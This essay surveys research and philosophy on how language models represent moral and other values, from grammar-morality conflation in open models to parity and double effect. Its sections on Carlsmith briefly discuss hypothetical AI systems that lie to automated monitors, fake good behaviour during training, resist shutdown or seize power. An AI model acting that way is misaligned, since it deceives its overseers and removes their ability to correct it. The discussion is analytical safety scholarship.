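### Early work on how models represent value

In *Value as Semantic Embedding* (2023), Leshinskaya and Chakroff tested whether GPT-3.5's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, distinguish moral value from hedonic value, or how pleasant something is for oneself. The embeddings distinguished both kinds of value from an unrelated attribute, but not from each other. For example, "winning the lottery" received a high moral value and "losing my wallet" a low one, though neither event is morally good or bad.

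Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how a model's representations affect its learning. In each round of their experiment, a simple learner chose one of ten described actions and received a reward based on how people had judged it. The learner started with a fixed table of how similar any two actions are, and the researchers varied how closely this table matched people's similarity judgments. Learners with more human-like tables took fewer bad actions while learning and did better on actions they had not encountered before.

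A small case of their mathematics shows why. Suppose a teacher has scored two thefts at −3 each, and the learner has to estimate the score of a third. If both thefts are equally similar to the new one, the learner's estimate is

estimate = (similarity of the new theft to the old ones) × (−3 − 3) / (1 + similarity of the old thefts to each other)

| Learner | New to old | Old to each other | Estimate |
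| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same similarities as the teacher | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.00 |
| Sees the new theft as a different kind of act | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| Sees the old thefts as different kinds of act | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.73 |

All three learners give the two old thefts exactly −3, so their verdicts on the cases they were taught are identical. On the new theft, the second learner is off by 1.6 and the third by about 0.7, although each differs from the teacher by the same amount in one of the similarities. This agrees with Wynn and colleagues' more general finding that mistakes about how new cases resemble old ones cause larger errors than mistakes about how the old ones resemble each other.

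In this experiment, however, human-like similarities are valuable because they lead to better choices. If a learner already matched people on every possible case, human-like similarities could not improve its verdicts, so anyone who wanted the learner to have them would need a different argument.

### Immoral sentences and bad grammar

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) again tested whether models keep kinds of value apart, this time with grammar and price. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral, such as selling fake cancer medicine, to very moral, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. They made four versions of each, with more and more grammatical errors. One group of people rated the 68 sentences for morality and another for grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05).

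For several open models, the correlation was much higher:

- 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B
- 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B
- 0.33 for Gemma-2 9B
- 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B

The conflation of grammar with morality appeared in these models' grammar ratings, not in their moral ratings. Gemma 3 27B's moral ratings correlated at 0.98 with people's moral ratings and hardly at all with grammar. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.80 with people's grammar ratings, but also at 0.40 with their moral ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 and that of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29, though both sentences were grammatical.

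The link between these models' moral and grammar ratings doesn't seem to arise just because atrocities and grammatical errors are both rare and the models give unusual text low ratings. Cho and colleagues measured how improbable each sentence was according to Qwen2.5 7B. Improbable sentences got lower grammar ratings but not clearly lower moral ones, and the two ratings still had a correlation of 0.40 among sentences matched for improbability. Model size doesn't seem to explain the effect either, since larger models did not show less of it.

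The large closed models did not confuse morality with grammar. Cho and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and newer ones exist. In three models, this confusion was already present in the internal representations before developers trained them to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues suspect it comes from ordinary text, where "good" describes deeds, meals and sentences alike.

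They then compared a model's internal activity for good and bad actions to find a direction that represents morality, and reversed the activity along it while the model rated grammar. In Qwen2.5 7B, reversing it in the middle layers brought the grammar ratings closer to people's. The reversal had no consistent effect on control questions, such as the size of animals. So the moral information was interfering with the grammar ratings, not just present while the model made them. The result varied by layer, though, and in preliminary checks, removing the moral activity instead of reversing it had not worked reliably.

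The experiment on price is less convincing. Each sentence mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on the nurse's wrist during the kidney donation. Some models, including the small closed model GPT-5.4 nano, gave higher economic ratings when the action was more moral. But Cho and colleagues compared these ratings with the objects' retail prices, not with people's ratings. The models had to rate the economic value of the sentence, and a donated kidney is arguably worth a great deal. People given the same instructions might also have considered the kidney.

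Of these studies, the one on grammar comes closest to showing a model that matches people's moral judgments without sharing all their distinctions. If researchers had asked only about morality, they would have found almost no difference between Gemma 3 27B's answers and a person's, but a difference appeared when they asked about something else.

Still, a correlation of 0.98 does not show that the models' ratings match people's. If a model rated every act two points higher than people do, the correlation would be 1, but some acts would move from wrong to permissible. Most of the 17 actions were also easy to judge. And the finding concerns the models' grasp of grammar more than their grasp of morality. A teacher who marks down an essay because its opinions offend her may have ordinary moral views and simply be bad at marking.

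### One pathway for manners and morals

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied whether a language model judges a theft with machinery specific to morality or with the same machinery it uses to judge bad manners. Their paper, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, covers 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

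Earlier researchers often called a model component moral because it responded differently to moral and neutral text. But a prompt that ends with "is morally" has at least three features that could cause this difference: it is about a moral matter, it calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and it contains the word "morally". To separate these features, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens (words or pieces of words). In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In a pair about manners, a guest greets or avoids the host of a party. Other pairs were about prudence, taste and evidence, and some described only better and worse things, such as a good and a bad harvest. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed.

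Liga and colleagues measured the model's verdict by how much more probable it made words like "acceptable" than words like "wrong" as the next word. They then looked for the attention heads that produced this verdict. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran the model on the worse phrase of a pair, replaced one head's output with that head's output for the better phrase, and measured how much the verdict changed.

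Almost every head had a larger effect on moral pairs than on an older set of neutral ones, so raw effects do little to identify which heads are specifically moral. Liga and colleagues therefore used each head's share of the total effect on a pair. If three heads move the verdict on one pair by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. On a pair where each effect is twice as large, the shares are the same.

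One experiment took the ten heads in each model that had looked most moral in an earlier search and tested them on new pairs. If these heads were specific to morality, they should have accounted for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it did not (0.84 to 0.96).

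Disabling the ten heads also weakened both kinds of verdict. With "morally" in the prompt, the models' preference for the better phrase fell by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the others. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, disabling these heads reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, while disabling ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

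The heads are involved in judging events as well as conduct. Liga and colleagues added pairs where something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt did not contain "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about manners and prudence. So they seem to belong to a general pathway for judging what is good or bad, at least where people are involved.

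Yet the models could tell the standards apart. When Liga and colleagues asked what each phrase was a matter of, the models gave the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This information had only a small effect on the moral verdict. The researchers removed or altered the internal direction associated with moral words in the eight smallest models. In seven of them, the preference for the better moral phrase weakened by 2% to 11%, and the other preferences weakened less or not at all.

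They could also work out the standard from the output of the ten heads, with a median accuracy of 83%, but ten random heads worked equally well. Finding information about a distinction somewhere inside a model is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that information there. This is a good reason to prefer experiments that change the model's workings over those that only read them.

A model that uses a shared pathway for morality and manners may still distinguish between them. A shared pathway also doesn't show that models differ from people, who may well use one too if moral judgment is one use of a general capacity for evaluating conduct. Some psychologists hold this view, while others think that moral judgment is a separate domain.

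Such a pathway may not explain the bad grammar ratings, even though Qwen2.5 7B was in both studies. If morality and grammar simply shared one, we might expect bad grammar to lower the moral ratings too, and it didn't. Liga and colleagues did not test grammar or price.

The results also cover only part of how a model judges. Disabling the ten heads left most of the preference intact, so other parts of the model may treat morality differently. And when the models chose between two options instead of completing a sentence with a word like "wrong", disabling the ten heads did more damage than disabling any random set of heads in only about half of the models.

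None of the 14 models gave perfect verdicts, but the method does not require models to make mistakes. Disabling ten heads could reveal a difference between two models with perfect verdicts, just as damage would reveal the different wiring of Models A and C. For instance, it might weaken verdicts on both morals and manners in one model but only on morals in the other. We would also need to know how people make these judgments to say which model judges as they do.

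## Which distinctions a value model needs

If a language model uses the same machinery to judge a theft and a rude guest, does anything go wrong? That depends on what people use the model for. A reasonable test is that a value model needs a distinction if some task people give it goes wrong without that distinction. Five tasks cover most of what anyone might want from such a model:

- choosing between acts
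- explaining verdicts, so that people can contest them
- judging new kinds of case
- revising verdicts when the facts change
- responding after a wrong, with blame, apology or repair

A filter that blocks harmful requests may never have to explain its decisions or draft an apology, but a model that advises a hospital's complaints department may have to do all five tasks.

The rules about harm, consent and broken promises illustrate the test. The bare list of five wrong rows gives the same eight verdicts as Model A, but it does not explain why an act was wrong or show what happens if two people consent. For those tasks, a model needs either Model A's division into two objections or Model C's two conditions, which work just as well.

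### Honesty and schmonesty

The test doesn't require a model to have human concepts if other concepts would do the same job. Joe Carlsmith argues for this in an essay on whether AI systems with alien motivations can be safe. The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that machine learning will give AI systems a complicated mix of strange drives, with catastrophic results once the systems are powerful. Carlsmith accepts that the drives may be strange and that a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous in a system that reshaped the whole future to serve it. He thinks developers should instead aim for a system that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

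He imagines two AI systems. One won't lie to gain power because it cares about honesty. The other cares about "schmonesty", which coincides with honesty throughout training and testing but differs in certain other cases. The schmonest system is still safe if the two concepts also coincide on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it a chance to go rogue, which are only a small part of the actual cases. Similarly, Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some bizarre imaginary act would be honest, but that alone is no reason to expect Bob to cheat.

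Carlsmith has a good reason to think that a rough match is enough for this purpose. An honest person rules out dishonest acts and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest act available. Suppose four acts score 9, 7, 6 and 2 for honesty, and 7, 6, 9 and 3 for schmonesty. A system that rules out everything below 5 keeps the same three acts whichever concept it uses, but one that looks for the highest score picks the first act for honesty and the third for schmonesty. Carlsmith makes the same point about images. A program can recognise cats well enough with a slightly odd concept of a cat, but it probably needs a concept much closer to ours to produce the most cat-like image possible.

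This seems right for choosing acts, but developers also need a way to know where the two concepts diverge. Suppose schmonesty forbids deceiving people but permits deceiving machines, and every listener in training was a person. The system may then lie the first time it reports to an automated monitor. A version that differed from honesty only about lies told in dreams would be almost as strange but harmless. Carlsmith concedes that alien concepts make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new cases, and that his argument gives no extra reassurance about systems that fake good behaviour during training. He thinks safety might be possible with alien concepts, but that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it".

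His safe system also needs at least one distinction that people draw, between an act it may not do and an outcome it tries to reduce. A fixed ranking of outcomes loses this distinction. If an act would be a lie, the system refrains, even if it will predictably tell five lies later as a result. A system that minimised its own lies would tell the one lie now, and a system that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown.

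Carlsmith's argument is about rejecting dangerous options, so it has little bearing on the other tasks. A schmonest adviser that explained its verdicts truthfully would cite a consideration that nobody else recognises.

### Verdicts that people can contest

Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, points out that people are at a serious disadvantage in contesting a verdict if they can't identify its grounds. Suppose a builder damages a neighbour's wall after promising not to touch it. Model A returns "wrong" on two grounds, harm without consent and a broken promise, but the builder sees only the verdict. He appeals with a consent form that the neighbour signed, and the verdict is still "wrong" because of the promise. Proving only that he never made the promise would also have failed, because the model would still find harm without consent. He would have to rebut both grounds to change the verdict,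 but he can't learn that from the verdict alone.

He could find out by asking for verdicts on all eight cases, though with many more features there would be far too many cases to ask about. He can therefore learn which facts are worth disputing from a richer set of verdicts, but getting an explanation takes much less work. If he wants to argue that the rule itself is bad, he may also need to know whether consent counts in an act's favour or only cancels an objection, and he can't learn this from the eight verdicts.

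Alison Hills's account of moral understanding supports asking for a grasp of reasons as well as correct verdicts. In one of her examples, a trustworthy friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without thinking the matter through. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. According to Hills, to understand why, she would need to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, both here and in similar cases. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses several possible objections to trusting other people's word on moral matters, including that we should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make our own judgments.

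A value model that learned from annotators' verdicts is in Eleanor's position, and so is a user who accepts the model's verdicts. Sharadin argues that training on human ratings gives us a machine that can be taught any moral view we choose. He says the machine is more like a device that accepts whatever we tell it about objects' weights than a scale that weighs them.

The abilities Hills describes are a useful specification for explaining verdicts. A model could store one explanation with each verdict, and a user could learn something from it. But if she asks what difference it would have made if the patient had agreed, the stored explanation is no help unless the model can apply it to the changed case. Developers can test for this ability by asking the model for more than verdicts. They should also check that the reasons it gives in one case predict its verdicts in others.

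*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues, against Hills, that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. If so, an inarticulate person who reliably knows what to do may understand morality perfectly well. Even if that is true, the builder would still need to know why the verdict went against him. Whatever understanding turns out to be, a model should have to explain its verdicts because other people have to live with them.

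Another objection concerns Hills's view that a virtuous person is her own moral compass and doesn't depend on someone else's. *Becoming One’s Own Moral Compass* argues that this takes more than grasping reasons. But it isn't obvious that developers should want a value model to be this independent. If Carlsmith is right about what to build, they should want a system that accepts correction.

### Moral, prudential and aesthetic value

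A man spends his savings on a boat he will hardly use and paints it a hideous orange. He has been foolish, and the boat is ugly, but he hasn't wronged anyone. A model with a single scale from good to bad might give the purchase the same score as a small theft. That might not matter while he is deciding whether to buy the boat, but it matters afterwards, because a thief owes somebody an apology and he doesn't. To respond to wrongs, a model therefore needs some way to distinguish them from other bad things. Some language models let morality affect their ratings of grammar or price, so developers can't assume that a model will keep such distinctions.

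More detailed verdicts would recover most of the lost distinctions. Developers can ask whether an act wrongs anyone, whether it is bad for the person who does it, and whether the result is ugly, instead of asking whether the act is good or bad.

Sharadin thinks it may be a mistake to train a model on moral value first and add the other kinds later, because values strengthen, weaken and silence one another as well as outweigh each other. If they only outweighed each other, a developer could teach a model each kind separately and then teach it the weights. A joke is sometimes funnier because its target is a terrible person, and less funny if everybody loves the target. Suppose people rate a clever joke at 9 when it is about a tyrant and at 5 when it is about a kindly nurse, and rate a feeble joke at 2 in both cases. Adding points for cleverness to points for the target can't produce these ratings,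 because changing the target would have to be worth four points for the clever joke and nothing for the feeble one.

This example shows that a model can't fully learn what is funny without learning some morality. A developer who starts with morality would worry more about the converse, that moral value depends on the other kinds, as it sometimes seems to. Refusing to pull a child out of a pond is wrong if the rescue would only ruin your shoes, but perhaps not if it would probably kill you, so the moral verdict depends on what is good for you. Still, a model trained only on moral verdicts might learn how much such sacrifices matter without learning anything else about what makes a life go well. Sharadin doesn't claim to prove that values are inseparable, but he argues that many philosophers take the idea seriously and that, if it is true, training on morality first has a built-in limit and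 may distort what the model learns.

Sharadin also points out that a model could represent every value correctly and still not settle what to do. People usually agree on whether undetected free-riding is useful, but disagree about whether to do it. He concludes that developers must either decide how to trade off values on users' behalf or let users choose, and that they should be open about it. This is a strong reason to keep the kinds of value separate inside a model, since a single score builds in a trade-off that users can't adjust.

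None of the five tasks depends on where the line between moral and other values falls. This matters because the line may vary from place to place. Different societies would probably disagree about whether eating in front of a person who is fasting is immoral or only rude, and Sharadin himself suspects that there may be no clean line between moral and other values. A model that copied one society's line would then be copying a local habit. But to decide whether to apologise for eating, we need to know only whether the person who was fasting has a complaint and how serious it is. We can leave open whether to call the complaint moral.

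### Final and instrumental value

A value model needs to distinguish what is valuable only as a means from what is also valuable for its own sake, so that it can revise its verdicts when circumstances change. Suppose a woman drives to her father's house every evening to cook for him, and then a reliable meal delivery service becomes available. The service makes her visits pointless only if their sole value was in keeping him fed. A model that recorded only that the visits are good would have no basis for either continuing or ceasing to recommend them.

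Asking for a verdict on the case with the delivery service would recover the distinction here. The method works whenever the means or the end could occur without the other, but sometimes neither could. For example, two people might both want to be free of debt and want nobody to have a claim on their money. One wants the first as a means to the second, and the other wants the second as a means to the first. A person is free of debt exactly when nobody has such a claim, so no case could satisfy one desire without the other. A model that confused these two people would therefore never recommend the wrong act to either of them, and would go wrong only if one of them asked it to explain the recommendation.

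The two categories may also be too few. Carlsmith describes an AI system that pursues some long-term outcome, such as making its owner money over ten years, only because she told it to. The system values the money neither for its own sake nor as a means to some later result it wants. Pursuing the money is what following the instruction consists in. If the owner changed her mind after a year, a system that valued the money for its own sake would have a reason to resist the new instruction, but the obedient system would not.

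### Wrong and blameworthy

Ana, a nurse, gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabeled the bottle, and the patient becomes very ill. Beth, another nurse, tries to poison a patient but picks up a bottle of sugar water by mistake. It is natural to say that Ana did the wrong thing but isn't to blame, and that Beth is very much to blame even though her patient came to no harm.

This distinction matters mainly after Ana has acted, because while deciding she can only go on what she knows. A model that returns a single verdict has to treat the bad label either as wrongdoing by Ana or as irrelevant. If the verdict is that she did wrong, her colleagues may reproach an innocent woman. If the verdict is only that she did nothing wrong, perhaps nobody tells the patient what happened or checks the other bottles.

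Some philosophers would say that Ana didn't act wrongly, because giving the drug was right in light of her evidence. This is partly a dispute about the word "wrong". The hospital can avoid it by asking a model separately whether the patient should have received that drug, whether Ana deserves blame, and whether anyone owes the patient an explanation or compensation. The answers are still verdicts, so a richer set of verdicts recovers the distinction.

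Apologies can require more than that. A contractualist and a consequentialist of Parfit's kind agree that the landlord was wrong to lie to his tenant about the gas leak. Suppose two models follow these theories and agree on every verdict, including who deserves blame and who owes compensation. The landlord asks each model to draft an apology that explains why his lie was wrong. The contractualist model writes that he put the tenant in danger and that she had every right to object. The consequentialist model writes that things would go worse if people generally accepted the principle he acted on. The tenant may well agree with this and still feel that nobody has apologised to *her*. The consequentialist model does the task badly, but comparing more verdicts would not have revealed this, because the models differ only in the grounds they give.

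A defender of the consequentialist theory could reply that the theory would also recommend the warmer letter, because warmer letters have better results. That would fix the draft, but the letter would then contain the contractualist's reason, and the model would have to represent that reason to write the letter.

### Harm intended and harm foreseen

Two doctors each give a dying patient the same large dose of morphine, and both know it may shorten the patient's life. Dr Reid wants to relieve the pain, while Dr Sand wants the patient dead. According to the traditional doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to aim at that harm. Other philosophers think that whether the dose is permissible doesn't depend on who gives it, and that the doctors' aims show only what sort of people they are.

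If the descriptions include what each doctor wants, two cases that differ only in this will show whether a judge thinks intention matters. We can also ask what the doctors should be allowed to do next. If the pain stops and the patient is still alive, Dr Sand has a reason to give more morphine but Dr Reid does not. A hospital deciding whom to leave in charge of the ward therefore needs the distinction, even if it thinks both doses were permissible.

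Since philosophers dispute whether intention affects permissibility, a developer who copies the ordinary human pattern may be copying a mistake. But a model can represent a distinction without giving it any weight, just as someone who rejects the doctrine of double effect can still tell the two doctors apart. If someone accuses Dr Reid of killing her patient, she will say that she never aimed at his death. A model that can't represent this claim can't assess it, even to conclude that it makes no difference.

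This answer may require too much, because the same argument implies that a model should be able to represent every distinction anyone has ever drawn, however confused or cruel. Some people think that members of a lower caste pollute food by touching it. A model may need to represent this belief to explain why a guest refused his dinner, but the belief should not make its verdict on the cook any worse. Developers can use the task test to identify which distinctions a model must be able to recognise, and a model can recognise a distinction while rejecting it. They can't use the test to decide which distinctions should affect the model's verdicts, because judging whether a verdict is wrong already requires a moral view, so Sharadin's conclusion that developers can't remain neutral about values applies here too.

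### Equally good and on a par

A student can't decide between a career in corporate law and one in philosophy, and neither seems better. If a model treats them as equally good, it should recommend law as soon as the firm adds $1,000 to the salary. That seems a poor reason to become a lawyer. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses a choice like this to illustrate the small-improvement argument, which she traces to Ronald de Sousa:

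1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the philosophy career.
2. The law career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original law career.
3. The law career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophy career.
4. So the law career and the philosophy career are not equally good either.

If the two careers were equally good, anything better than the law career would also be better than the philosophy career. The better-paid law career would then be better than the philosophy career, which contradicts the third line.

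Many philosophers conclude that such careers are incomparable. Chang argues that some such pairs are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She compares, for example, the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. We can improve Talentlessi in tiny steps, each in a single respect, until he is as creative as Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no such step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

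A standard reward model can't represent the student's view of her options. Suppose people like her choose law over philosophy half the time, better-paid law over law 99% of the time, and better-paid law over philosophy half the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 50% means that law and philosophy have the same reward, and 99% means that better-paid law has a reward about 4.6 higher than law. Better-paid law must then also have a reward about 4.6 higher than philosophy, so the formula predicts that people choose it over philosophy 99% of the time, which contradicts the 50% we supposed.

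Giving each career a range of scores doesn't obviously help. If law runs from 40 to 60 and better-paid law from 41 to 61, the ranges overlap, so a rule that counts one career as better only when its whole range lies above the other's would imply that the pay rise is no improvement. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang offers a mathematical proof that no interval representation is compatible with parity.

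Perhaps one career is better and the student can't tell which. Chang replies with a simpler choice, between a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. Someone may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better than the first but no better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of. This reply is convincing for drinks but less so for careers, because people are often wrong about which career would be better for them.

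Vagueness is a more serious worry. In another version of Chang's argument, the lawyer's salary changes by a dollar at a time. With enough money the law career is better than the philosophy career, and with little enough it is worse. If a single dollar can never take it from worse to better, at some salary it must be neither. It can't be equally good there, because fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, a difference of only a dollar. But people can use similar steps to argue that a man with a full head of hair is bald, since one hair never makes the difference. *The small improvement argument* (2008) claims that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words like "better". In later work Chang agrees that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness, and says this is why she argued separately against the vague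 reading. In *Heaps and Chains* (2014), Elson thinks her defence fails for the steps from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, which he regards as either the same kind of argument as the baldness one or an argument that won't persuade anyone who doubts parity.

Others deny that there are any such pairs. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that the logic of comparative words guarantees that, of any two things we can assess for goodness, one is at least as good as the other. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to their arguments that rely on the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. If this seemingly harmless principle also holds for "very good", "fairly good" and every other such threshold, it leaves little room for pairs in which neither is better.

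A careers adviser does not need answers to most of these questions. The table shows what the student would learn from a fully informative model under each theory.

| How the careers compare | Is law better than philosophy? | Is better-paid law better than philosophy? | Would more facts help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally good | no | yes | no |
| On a par | no | no | no |
| Incomparable | no | no | no |
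| Vague | no definite answer | no definite answer | no |
| One is better, but she can't tell which | unknown | unknown | yes |

Richer verdicts therefore separate equality from parity, as long as developers also ask about the improved option. An adviser needs that distinction because, if it treated two careers that are on a par as equal, a trivial bonus could decide between them. It also needs to recognise ignorance, so that it can tell the student when to find out more. The verdicts don't separate parity from incomparability. Chang thinks this difference matters in practice, because she holds that we can justify a choice only between comparable options. But in both cases neither career is better and a small bonus doesn't settle the choice, so it is hard to see how an adviser's advice to the student would differ.

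On either view, the adviser must not treat "neither is better" as permission to swap freely. Suppose the student has an offer from the law firm that pays the extra $1,000. She gives it up for philosophy, since neither is better, and then gives up philosophy for a law job at the original salary, for the same reason. Each swap looked acceptable, but she ends up with the same legal career for $1,000 less. To prevent this, the model would have to keep a record of her first offer and compare it with the last one.
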